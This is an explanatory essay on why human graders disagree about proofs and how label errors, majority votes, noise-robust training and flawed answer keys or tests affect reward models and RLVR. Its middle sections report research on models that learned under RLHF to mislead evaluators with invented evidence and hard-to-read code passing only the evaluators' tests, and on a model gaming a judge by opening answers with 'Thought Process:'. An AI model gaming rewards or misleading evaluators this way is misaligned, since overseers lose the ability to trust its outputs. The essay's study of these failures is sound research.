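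In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted errors designed to lose particular points under the marking scheme. Two annotators graded the resulting 48 solutions. Their marks were identical 58% of the time, within one point 85% of the time, and within two points 94% of the time. Their weighted kappa was 0.76. This version of kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a difference of three points counts nine times as much as a difference of one.

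In a second check, two experts graded 50 solutions in which a language model had inserted the errors. Their marks never differed by more than one point, but were identical only 51% of the time. Graders with a good scheme seem to agree to within about a point, which is probably good enough for ranking proofs by quality. But if a developer needs a yes or a no, a one-point difference may change the answer.

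Agreement on graduate mathematics depends on which graders are compared. *GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 11 proof problems in graph theory, the study of networks of points and lines. Three experienced graders of graduate courses compared every proof with a reference solution, without knowing which model had written the proof. They scored each proof 0, 0.5 or 1 and then converted their own scores into verdicts of correct or incorrect. Kappa for the three pairs of graders was 0.77, 0.69 and 0.57 when the models were given only the problem. It was 0.48, 0.83 and 0.52 for the same pairs when the models were also told to reason step by step.

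The averages, 0.68 and 0.61, show fairly good agreement, but each is based on only 55 proofs. With so few proofs, changing one verdict moves a pair's kappa by about 0.05, so the differences between pairs may be partly due to chance. Nader and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to proofs that deserve partial credit. Each grader had to decide alone whether to mark a proof worth 0.5 as correct or incorrect.

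Agreement between graders can vary widely within a single assignment. In *When LLMs Help*, Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had a graduate and an undergraduate teaching assistant each grade the same 30 student submissions to a five-part proof problem. Using the course's rubric, the two assistants agreed on the quality of the solution in 86.67% of cases. They agreed on every submission for the second part but on only 70% for the fourth. With 30 submissions per part, the 95% confidence interval for the 70% figure is 53% to 87%.

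The assistants agreed more about writing quality (95.33%) than about whether the solution was right. We would expect the opposite if judging writing were more subjective than judging correctness. The higher agreement may only mean that most students received the same mark for writing, which would increase the agreement expected by chance. We can't rule this out from the percentages alone.

### Why arguments divide annotators more than answers do

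Annotators agree much more about short answers than about reasoning. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026), two annotators compared 400 short answers with reference answers and agreed on 97.5% of them, with a kappa of 0.95. About half of the answers were wrong by design, so chance agreement was near 50% and the high percentage reflects real consistency.

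The gap seems to depend on how hard the annotator's own task is, and difficult problems alone don't explain it. Both mathematics sets in Chauhan and colleagues' sample produced a kappa of 0.97, even though GPT-4o answered only a quarter of the problems in one of them correctly. An annotator can compare two final answers without being able to solve the problem. Agreement was lowest, at 0.85, on a set of factual questions whose reference answers the researchers suspect were ambiguous. In ProcessBench, harder problems meant harder arguments to follow, and agreement fell steadily from one set to the next.

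The number of steps doesn't explain much either. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) asked people with no special expertise to find the first logical mistake in model-written reasoning about four simple tasks: sorting words, tracking shuffled objects, arithmetic and logical deduction. At least three people read each piece. Their agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for any number of annotators, was between 0.979 and 0.998.

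The word-sorting solutions averaged 11.7 steps, more than the flawed solutions in any of the ProcessBench sets. In one, a model put four words in order but dropped "hypochlorite" from the list at its fourth step, then restored it in the final answer. A careful reader can see that the word is missing. Tyen and colleagues chose the tasks partly because mistakes in them were likely to be unambiguous, so their results show what annotators can achieve when errors are clear and can't be extended to proofs in general. But they do show that finding the first error in a chain of reasoning isn't inherently a matter of opinion.

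Very long answers may still be harder to grade. In the graph theory study, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite averaged 3,976 words per proof, and 7,611 when told to reason step by step, while GPT-5 averaged 243, and 310 with the same instruction. The graders said they struggled to find the core argument in Gemini's answers. Yet as answers grew longer, kappa fell from 0.77 to 0.48 for one pair of graders and rose from 0.69 to 0.83 for another, so length didn't affect all graders in the same way.

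Vague standards of completeness are another possible cause of disagreement. Annotators for ProcessBench had to treat a missing justification as an error, but they relied on their own expertise to decide which justifications were necessary, and mathematicians differ in how much detail they expect. The Open Proof Corpus offers some evidence that this is not the main cause. Its coordinator reviewed disagreements throughout the project and rewrote unclear instructions. Most of the inconsistencies came from errors that one judge had overlooked, which clearer instructions could not fix. Mahinpei and colleagues also found that teaching assistants often disagreed because one of them had missed a mistake.

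The assistants' disagreement with an AI grader was instead about standards. The system often found the same mistakes as the assistants but deducted more marks for them, and it also deducted marks for skipped steps that the course allowed. The two causes of disagreement need different remedies, since a marking scheme can settle how many marks to deduct for a known mistake but can't make a tired grader notice it.

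Researchers usually gave annotators reference solutions in these studies, so missing references can't account for the disagreement that remains. The ProcessBench annotators had them and still couldn't agree on three in ten solutions. A reference solution shows one way to reach the answer, and a model may use another. Marking schemes may improve agreement more, although none of these studies tested this by having people grade the same proofs with and without one. Ma and colleagues made that comparison with language models as graders. With no supporting material, o3's marks differed from the experts' by 1.68 points on average. A reference solution reduced the difference to 1.33, a marking scheme to 1.07, and both together to 0.96.

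These results suggest that annotators disagree mainly because errors in hard arguments are difficult to see, and secondarily because they have different standards for how complete an argument must be. This is an inference from studies that differ in many ways at once, including their graders, problems and scales. Even so, it implies that agreement can be improved. Qualified graders agree well when they have practised together and share a detailed grading scheme, and developers can pay to create these conditions.

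A marking scheme also moves part of the judgement to whoever writes it. In ProofBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the marking schemes, and experts considered about 85% of them reasonable and high-quality. Graders could depart from a scheme when a proof took a different valid route. But two graders who follow the same poor scheme will agree because they make the same mistake.

### What happens to disputed items

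Most researchers don't publish the disagreement along with the labels. Zheng and colleagues dropped solutions without three matching votes. The school-mathematics study lost about 20% of its data when the researchers removed unreliable annotators and ambiguous problems. Tyen and colleagues took the majority label. The ProofBench experts discussed every difference of more than one point until they reached a consensus, and the final dataset contains the agreed mark.

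Each choice is sensible for a benchmark, which needs labels that experts can settle on. But it makes the annotators' judgements look more consistent than they were. ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions, each with one definite label, and excludes those for which five mathematicians could not produce three matching labels. A model that learns to match those labels has faced an easier test than the annotators did, because the hardest cases are missing. The same model may later have to grade another system's solutions, including the kind that the researchers discarded.

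Agreement can also depend, for a similar reason, on which models wrote the proofs. Ma and colleagues had experts grade proofs by two weaker models, and about 70% of the proofs earned no points. Their automated grader's scores were much closer to the experts' on this set, because hopeless proofs are easy to recognise. For that reason, they used the strongest provers available for their main dataset. Agreement on weak models' proofs is therefore a poor guide to how well graders will handle proofs by strong models, whose errors are harder to find.

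In fewer than 1% of cases, mostly olympiad problems, ProcessBench discarded a solution even though its annotators agreed that every step was correct, because the final answer didn't match the reference. Correct steps can't lead to a wrong answer, so unless the reference was mistaken, at least three mathematicians had missed an error in the same solution. The researchers could catch these cases because the problems had known answers. If the solution had been a proof with no final answer to check, the annotators' agreed verdict would have gone into the dataset as ground truth.

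## Shared errors, personal standards and what training does with them

When several ProcessBench annotators missed the same error, each may have had a separate lapse of attention, or the error may have been one that most readers overlook. Anyone buying labels needs to know which is more likely, because adding annotators helps much more with lapses than with errors that are hard to spot.

### How a majority vote amplifies bias

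Suppose five judges work independently and each labels a proof correctly 60% of the time. The majority is right when at least three of them are right:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

There are 10 ways to choose which three judges are right and 5 ways to choose which four are, which is where the 10 and the 5 come from. The majority is therefore right 68% of the time. With 101 judges, enough to remove most of the noise, it would be right about 98% of the time.

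If the proof contains a false step that looks plausible, each judge might be right only 40% of the time. By the same calculation, a majority vote is then right 32% of the time with five judges and about 2% of the time with 101. The judges haven't copied one another, but the same step misleads most of them. A vote strengthens whatever tendency the individual judges have, so adding judges makes the result worse when each is more likely to be wrong than right.

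A judge's average accuracy can hide this. Suppose half the proofs in a collection are straightforward, and judges get them right 80% of the time, while the other half are misleading, and judges get them right 40% of the time. Each judge is still right on 60% of proofs overall, but a larger panel no longer helps much:

| Judges on the panel | Right on straightforward proofs | Right on misleading proofs | Right overall |
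|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 94% | 32% | 63% |
| 101 | over 99% | 2% | 51% |

The panel of 101 does worse than a single judge. Its votes would split about 61 to 40 on a typical misleading proof. From that split, the developer might infer that the proof is hard, but not that the majority is wrong. *Diversity in Proof Appraisal* (Inglis and Aberdein, 2014) describes the extreme case, a "spurious consensus" in which mathematicians are all wrong in the same way.

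### Mathematicians with different standards

A bias can also be particular to one judge. A strict grader who rejects any proof that skips a routine step will reject the same proof again, so asking that grader twice doesn't help. Asking other people helps only if lenient graders balance the strict ones.

In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research-active mathematicians whether a purported proof in undergraduate calculus was valid, to test whether mathematicians share a standard. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument. Those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it.

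The researchers also presented people who had accepted the argument with a reason that other mathematicians had given for rejecting it. Most kept their original verdict, which suggests that they hadn't simply overlooked the problem. Some may have been reluctant to back down, but more likely they didn't consider the problem serious enough to make the proof invalid. Inglis and colleagues conclude that contemporary mathematicians don't share a single standard of validity. In the Open Proof Corpus, by contrast, most inconsistencies came from errors that one judge had missed.

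When standards differ between groups, a majority verdict depends on who is on the panel. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of applied mathematicians and 30% of pure mathematicians would accept a certain argument. A majority of a panel of five applied mathematicians would then accept it 84% of the time, compared with 16% for a panel of five pure mathematicians. A developer who recruited more people from the same department would get more consistent labels, but still wouldn't know which group was right.

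A later study, *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof* (Weber and Czocher, 2019), limits how far this result extends. It asked 94 mathematicians whether each of five arguments qualified as a proof. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021), in *What do mathematicians mean by proof?*, report that a computer-assisted proof convinced 62% of the participants and a purely visual one 39%, but that more than 98% agreed on the other three arguments. They accepted two typical textbook proofs and rejected an argument that offered only empirical evidence.

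From these percentages, we can calculate the chance that two mathematicians picked at random would give the same label. It is 53% (0.62² + 0.38²) for the computer-assisted proof and 52% for the visual proof, barely above the 50% expected if they chose by coin toss. For each of the other three arguments, it is at least 96%.

Weber and Czocher found that the participants regarded the two disputed arguments as atypical. The participants also knew that many colleagues might disagree with them, and thought their own judgement depended on context. So they were disagreeing about whether to count a picture or a computation as proof, rather than half the profession making a mistake. A developer could settle that question in the instructions to annotators. The participants largely agreed about typical proofs that use standard methods.

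That consensus supports using expert labels on ordinary proofs, but none of the five arguments was an ordinary-looking proof with a hidden mistake. Mathematicians evidently recognise a textbook proof and know that examples don't establish a general claim. This doesn't show that they would notice one failed step out of twenty. They also disagreed about the calculus argument, which was elementary, so familiar subject matter doesn't guarantee agreement.

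Mathematicians differ widely about the quality of a proof as well. Inglis and Aberdein asked 112 of them, including 47 doctoral students, how accurately each of 20 adjectives described a short proof of the Sylvester-Gallai theorem. The theorem guarantees that for any finite set of points that don't all lie on one line, some line passes through exactly two of them. The proof came from *Proofs from the Book*, a collection of especially elegant proofs that describes this one as "simply the best".

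About 60% rated the proof below the midpoint of the scale for beauty, and 32% rated it above. Their scores for precision, which combined adjectives such as "careful" and "rigorous", also varied widely. Neither research area nor career stage predicted the ratings. The study didn't collect judgements of whether the proof was valid, so it isn't direct evidence about labels of correctness. But an annotator who picks the better of two valid proofs applies standards like these, and a reward model trained on such comparisons learns whichever standards were most common among its annotators.

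Mathematicians may also apply different standards to the same text depending on who they think wrote it. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians evaluations of proof* tested this by attributing identical arguments to either a colleague or an undergraduate. Most mathematicians accepted the arguments when they came from a colleague but were more critical when they came from a student. In interviews, they said their verdict on student work depended on the goals of the course, the instructor's expectations and the type of assessment.

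Marking a student more strictly can be reasonable, because an examination tests whether the student can supply the missing steps. But an argument's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. Annotators on an AI project usually know that a model wrote the proofs. If knowing this makes them stricter or more lenient, it could shift all their labels in the same direction, and comparing the labels with each other wouldn't reveal the shift.

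### Errors that many readers share

People's mistakes about logic also follow patterns. One is the tendency to judge an argument by whether we believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. In studies using syllogisms, which are short arguments with two premises and a conclusion, people accept invalid ones more often when they believe the conclusion and reject valid ones more often when they don't. An example of an invalid syllogism with a believable conclusion is that all birds lay eggs, penguins lay eggs, and therefore penguins are birds. If we replace penguins with turtles, the premises are still true but the conclusion is false.

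A faulty proof of a true theorem can lead to the same mistake. Someone who knows that the theorem holds has less reason to suspect each step. Kempe's and Dehn's faulty arguments both supported true claims. This extrapolates from syllogisms to proofs, and trained mathematicians may resist the bias better than most people. But the statements in textbooks and competitions are nearly always true, so annotators who grade proofs of them have a reason to check less carefully on almost every item.

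Less experienced readers have trouble even with short proofs. Weber (2008) describes a study in which 13 mathematics undergraduates judged a flawed proof in real analysis, the theory behind calculus. Only six rejected it, and only two had a legitimate mathematical reason. A majority vote would not have rejected the proof, and four of the six correct labels would have been right by accident. This result can't show whether the students shared an error or were guessing, because 13 people guessing would also produce about six or seven rejections.

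Weber also describes a study of eight undergraduates who judged attempted proofs that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n. At first they did no better than chance, but they improved when the interviewer's questions made them reflect. This suggests that some errors come from reading too quickly, and that a developer could reduce them by giving annotators more time or better prompts.

The style of an answer can mislead readers too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) cites earlier findings that people approve flawed answers that are assertive, long or flattering. The finding about assertiveness comes from Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), who argued that human feedback is not a gold standard because confident wording affects how factually accurate people think an answer is. An assertive tone is easy for a language model to learn, so the effect of this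 bias may grow during training.

### What a reward model learns from wrong labels

Random errors and shared errors have different effects on training. Suppose that annotators who made no mistakes would prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and that each recorded label then has a probability e of flipping, whichever answer it favours. A label can favour A because the annotator preferred A and the label didn't flip, or because the annotator preferred B and it did:

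P(label favours A) = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

If p is 0.9 and e is 0.2, the result is 0.74, so A is still ahead. As long as e is below one half, a larger p always gives a larger result, and random flips don't change which answer wins in the long run.

Randomly flipped labels weaken the signal. If 20% of labels are flipped, a 90% preference appears as 74%, and the score difference in the Bradley-Terry formula falls from 2.2 to 1.0. At the same flip rate, a developer needs roughly 2.8 times as many labels to detect a nearly even preference equally well.

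A shared bias pushes labels in one direction. Suppose 90% of annotators would otherwise choose A, but half of them choose B because it is more persuasive, though wrong. If nobody switches the other way, the share of labels favouring A falls from 90% to 45%. The reward model then learns to score the wrong answer higher, and more labels only make that outcome more certain.

Random errors also give the language model nothing to exploit, because no feature of the answers predicts them. But if B won because it sounded confident, the reward model can learn to score confident answers highly. Reinforcement learning will then favour confident answers on other prompts too, including ones no annotator has seen.

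### Models that became more convincing without becoming more correct

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF has this effect on real evaluators. Earlier researchers had made models misleading on purpose, for example by instructing them to deceive people. Wen and colleagues used standard training to see whether a model would learn to mislead people when nobody intended it to, and compared the model before and after.

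They chose two tasks with answers they could check. In the reading task, the model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem, 34 on average. Both models were small, with about 7 billion parameters each.

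For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments for that task, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. For programming, they had too few human labels to train a reward model. Their evaluators in a pilot study had mostly checked programs by writing simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark.

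Evaluators then judged outputs on 250 questions per task without knowing whether they came from before or after RLHF. The 35 people who judged the reading task were mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and they had three minutes per answer. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run the code on their own test cases. Both groups were paid more for correct verdicts.

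After RLHF, evaluators approved more outputs in all three experiments. Approval rose by 6.0 percentage points with the task-specific reward model, 9.4 with the general one and 14.3 for programming, while correctness barely improved. The evaluators also became worse at their job:

| Reward used in training | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after RLHF | Verdicts that were mistaken, before and after RLHF |
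|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from a change in which questions it failed. In their summary, Wen and colleagues give the increases as 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for code, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, both rates rose by about 60%.

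In the first row, evaluators' accuracy fell from 57% to less than 42%. Below 50%, majority voting makes accuracy worse. If every question were equally hard and evaluators judged independently, a majority of five would have been right 63% of the time before training and 34% after it.

The researchers checked several other explanations. Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming, so the result didn't come from a few gullible evaluators. Evaluators also didn't put less effort into checking outputs written after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on programs written after it (558 seconds on average, compared with 540).

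To test whether reinforcement learning itself makes outputs more persuasive, whatever the reward, the researchers trained models on true correctness instead. These models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less when they were wrong. This is good evidence that the flawed reward caused most of the problem.

The outputs suggest how the models gained approval. On the reading task, the model already invented evidence before RLHF, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. After RLHF, evaluators found its invented evidence more convincing, and one accepted a wrong answer because of made-up statistics. Its arguments also became more consistent. Before training, they sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which exposed the mistake.

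After RLHF, the programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated structure, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. Wrong programs from before RLHF typically failed the first test, whereas some from after RLHF passed all three to five that an evaluator wrote. In one case, the post-RLHF program passed all its evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The pre-RLHF program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, and evaluators could easily see what was wrong with it.

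Afterwards, a developer may not notice the problem, because spot checks depend on the same kind of human judgement. Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, an automatic detector that checks a model's internal activity for signs of misbehaviour. A similar probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but theirs did little better than guessing on the model trained with RLHF.

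Evaluators in the study had only minutes, which limits what it can show about human labels in general. Experts with more time might not have been fooled as often. But developers also collect labels under time pressure, and Wen and colleagues point out that crowdsourced ratings often come from untrained users who spend about a minute on each. Giving annotators more time wouldn't necessarily fix the training either. The people whose judgements trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit, yet acceptance of wrong answers rose slightly more with that model than with the general one.

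Three to five readers without a time limit also determined the answer key for the reading task, so that experiment compares quick human judgements with slower collective ones. The programming task has a firmer standard of correctness, but its reward was only a fairly close imitation of human evaluation. The reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, while evaluators correlated with each other at 0.63 and with true correctness at 0.49. Even so, the programming result shows the risk of training on two easy tests as much as the risk of training on human labels.

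The experiments support the premise that a model trained on labels learns the annotators' mistakes. They also show that training can make those mistakes more frequent. An annotator's error rate on today's outputs may therefore underestimate their error rate on outputs from a model trained on their approval. Mathematical proofs, which nobody in the study judged, give a model similar opportunities to mislead annotators, since a proof can be fluent, consistent and hard to follow at the point where it fails.

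### Whether noise-robust training recovers the truth

Researchers who work on preference training accept that labels contain errors, but argue that a training method can estimate which labels are unreliable and give them less weight. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that in modern datasets, often 20% to 40% of preference pairs are wrong or inconsistent. It also cites evidence that raising the error rate by ten percentage points can lower a model's score by tens of points in comparisons with other models.

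Their method alternates between two steps. It first estimates the probability w that each label is correct:

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

Here η is the annotator's estimated reliability, and p is the probability, according to the model in training, that the annotator chose the better answer. The method then updates the model, giving each label a weight of w and the opposite label a weight of 1 − w. It also resets each annotator's reliability to the average w of that person's labels, and repeats the process. The assumption is the same as in the flip formula above, with η equal to 1 − e.

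If an annotator has a reliability of 0.9 and the model rates both answers as equally likely to be better, p is 0.5 and w is 0.9, so the method relies on the annotator's record alone. If the model instead assigns a 95% probability that the annotator chose the worse answer, p is 0.05 and w falls to 0.32, so the method trains mostly on the opposite of what the annotator said. This is useful if the annotator clicked the wrong button, but harmful if the annotator was the only person to notice a mistake in a persuasive answer that the model had already learned to favour.

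Cao and colleagues combined their method with four existing ways of training on preferences and tested each combination on two models. The method improved the results every time. The largest gain, seven percentage points, came on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares a system's answers with reference answers. The method also helped on MultiPref, a dataset of labels from 227 human annotators, where it could estimate each person's reliability separately. The tests measured how often another model preferred the answers, not whether the answers were correct.

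The paper also proves that the estimates converge to each annotator's true reliability, provided that the model's probabilities already match the true preferences. This assumes the problem is already solved, because a model that met the condition wouldn't need the labels. The researchers acknowledge that the method might treat wrong labels as reliable if the model started out badly misaligned. They tested the estimates by treating GPT-4o's labels as the truth and adding random errors, and the estimates tracked the error rate closely. This is good evidence about random errors, but the test included no bias that GPT-4o shared with the annotators and couldn't have detected one.

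*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates annotators' reliability from their labels alone. For each annotator, the method estimates how often that person would choose A, B or a tie when the "latent true preference" is A, when it is B and when it is a tie. It adjusts its estimates of the latent preferences and the reliabilities together until they fit the recorded labels as well as possible.

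This can do better than a simple majority vote. Suppose the method has estimated one annotator's reliability at 95% and two others' at 60%, and the first disagrees with the other two about which of two answers is better. If both answers were equally likely beforehand and the annotators' errors are independent, the first annotator has an 89% chance of being right, so the method can correctly overrule the majority.

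The method can fail when annotators share errors. Imagine five annotators who judge 100 pairs of proofs, 20 of which contain a persuasive wrong proof. Three annotators prefer the wrong proof in all 20 of those pairs, the other two never do, and all five judge the remaining 80 pairs correctly. The explanation that best fits these labels is that the majority is always right. The method would therefore rate the three annotators at about 100% accuracy and the other two at about 80%, which is the reverse of the truth. It would also record the wrong answer as the true preference for all 20 misleading pairs.

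The second half of the method would reinforce this, because it gives more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. With five equally reliable annotators, the scaling that Huang and colleagues preferred gives a unanimous pair a weight of 0.88 and a pair that splits them three to two a weight of 0.51. This is sensible for matters of taste, since there is little point in training a model hard on a choice that divides its users. But if all five annotators overlook the same gap in a proof, their mistake gets the highest weight.

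Huang and colleagues don't claim to have solved this. They write that the latent preference is "not intended to force a single objectively correct answer", and they contrast the open-ended tasks they study with mathematics and coding, which typically have objective answers. Their method generally improved the results of three training methods on the open-ended tasks, again according to comparisons by language models. It also treated more pairs as uncertain, classing 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% when every annotator counted equally. It left those ties out of training.

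Noise-robust training recovers a more careful consensus. If annotators are usually right and their errors are independent, that consensus will usually be correct, and the method finds it with fewer labels. Developers can't tell from labels alone whether those conditions hold, because a shared mistake and a shared insight produce the same pattern of agreement. Wen and colleagues needed test suites and reference answers to measure how often evaluators were wrong. To find out whether annotators share a mistake, a developer needs at least some items whose correct answers come from a source other than those annotators' votes.

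## Answer keys and tests as a substitute for opinion

A verified reference, such as an answer key or a test suite, is the usual source of correct answers that don't depend on annotators' votes. Developers have long scored models against such references, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) also uses them for training.

### How RLVR turns a check into a reward

Suppose the answer to a problem is 12. The model writes eight solutions and puts each final answer in a marked place. A program extracts each answer and compares it with the reference. A match earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0. For a programming task, the program runs the model's code against the tests instead.

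A training algorithm then makes the rewarded solutions more likely. DeepSeek's algorithm for R1, called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each solution's reward, r, with the rewards of the other solutions to the same problem:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Training makes a solution more likely when A is positive and less likely when it is negative. If two of the eight solutions are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A is 1.73 for each right solution and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all eight are right or all eight wrong, A is zero for every solution and the model learns nothing from the problem.

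*Tulu 3* (2024), which named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), used a reward of 10 for a correct answer and kept RLHF's penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Half of its 29,946 training prompts were school and competition mathematics problems, and the other half were instructions with constraints that a program could check. Adding a reward model's scores to the result of the check worked less well than using the check alone. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, report that RLVR now underpins most open reasoning models.

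### The judgement that RLVR removes

*Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) says that RLVR eliminates the subjectivity of RLHF. This is true of one kind of judgement, the verdict on each output. A program that compares only final answers does not check the argument, so invented evidence of the kind that misled Wen and colleagues' evaluators earns no reward.

People still choose the problems, write the reference answers and tests, and decide what counts as a match. They can make mistakes at any of these steps, and the grading program then repeats each mistake on every output it affects.

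### Wrong answers in the key

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions from many subjects. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked its answer key in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation separately, several models attempted each question eight times, and a second group of experts made the final decision. They approved 668 items unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle the other 689.

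Some revisions corrected only a question's wording or its explanation, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong answers. Still, 36.8% of the mathematics items that failed the first check had an invalid answer.

One question was about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another is used to accept or reject each piece. The probability of accepting a piece is the second model's probability for it divided by the first's, capped at 1. The question was what happens when the same model is used for both roles. The two probabilities are then equal, so the acceptance rate is exactly 1. The answer key gave a rate below 1 because its author had confused the algorithm with small rounding differences between hardware operations, so a model that answered correctly was marked wrong.

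On questions whose text or answer the experts had changed, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%. Across all the text questions, the corrections raised the scores of the seven models in the paper's main results by 7.8 to 11.5 percentage points but did not change their order. The new scores may be slightly too high because models helped to find the errors. Reviewers had more reason to re-examine a question when the models disagreed with the key than when the models gave the same wrong answer as the key.

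Wrong keys do more damage in training. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) re-examined a dataset from earlier experiments, which had suggested that models learn almost as well from wrong answers as from right ones. The dataset's answers were supposedly all wrong, but about 16% were right. Some had been marked wrong because the key listed only one of several valid answers, and others because the comparison program missed that two expressions were equal. When Zhu and Kang removed these items and trained a model on the rest, it scored 8 to 10 points lower than a model trained on correct answers, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

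Zhu and Kang also measured the effect of naturally occurring human errors in BIRD, a dataset that pairs English questions with the database queries that answer them. They took 600 of its training examples and corrected 372 (62%). Across five models, training on the original version gave 5–12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected one.

Not all errors are this harmful. If a checker accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of right ones, purely at random, the training signal shrinks by a factor that Gupta and Joshi write as:

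J = 1 − a − b

When both shares equal e, J is 1 − 2e, the same factor by which random flips weaken human labels. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, which gives a J of 0.2, and the model still reached 72%, compared with about 76% without errors. Another model's training collapsed when 30% were reversed, so the formula is only a rough guide. In Zhu and Kang's mathematics dataset, a model had produced the wrong answers itself, so the key rewarded mistakes that the model already tended to make. They tested several algorithms meant to compensate for errors in the reward, but with half the answers wrong, none did noticeably better than ordinary GRPO.

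### Right answers that the program rejects

Even with a correct key, a program may reject a right answer written in a different form, such as "180 minutes" when the reference is "3 hours". *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used matching programs on answers to mathematics problems. More than 99% of the answers the programs accepted were right, but the programs also rejected 14% of right answers on average, and 22% on the hardest dataset. The rejection rate was higher for stronger models, which solve problems whose answers are harder to match.

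In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 226,000 answers that one matching program had marked wrong and asked two language models to judge them again. Both models considered 38.5% of the answers correct. The researchers then read 200 of these and found only one mistake. The 38.5% is the share of rejections that were mistaken, a different measure from the 14%, which is partly why it is higher. The most common cause of mistaken rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and notation.

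In training, these mistakes can penalize a right solution. If the program rejects one of the two right solutions in the earlier example, that solution gets −0.38, the same as the six wrong ones. If it rejects both, the model learns nothing from a problem it has solved twice. At one point early in Xu and colleagues' training runs, half the problems had no right solution in the group by the program's grading, compared with 35% by the language models'.

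In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four answer-matching programs, two of them different settings of the same software, without needing a judge. She rewrote reference answers in ways that kept their meaning, such as adding a full stop, so any rejection had to be a mistake. The programs accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. For one program's default setting, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures.

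Xin also found that one program accepted wrong answers because it allowed a relative difference of 0.01%. For example, it accepted 10,001 when the correct answer was 10,000. It accepted every off-by-one answer it judged when the correct answer was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller. These figures don't show how often models write such answers, but they show that many matching errors have simple causes. Making the software ignore a final full stop, for example, fixes that error for every later answer.

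Differences in wording or notation are harder to handle with fixed rules. Xu and colleagues trained a small language model to recheck every answer the matching program rejects. Gupta and Joshi put the gain at 2.6 to 2.8 points, with each training step taking 6% longer. Huang and colleagues used a similar combination and raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3%.

Huang and colleagues then trained a second checker, which judged a fixed set of answers more accurately. But the model trained with it learned to get wrong answers approved, and the best average accuracy was only 55.6%. Using a model to judge answers can therefore bring back some of the problem that RLVR was meant to remove. Gupta and Joshi describe an extreme case in which 94% of a model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", because the judging model tended to approve responses that began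 this way.

### Tests that are too strict or too loose

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from open-source Python projects. A model receives the code and a description of a problem, and must write a code change that passes tests it can't see. The tests come from the project's own fix for the problem. OpenAI selected the tasks in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, after three experts reviewed each one.

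OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular implementation details. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name missing from the task description, so a working fix that used a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. For example, one project had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests covered all three although the description mentioned only one.

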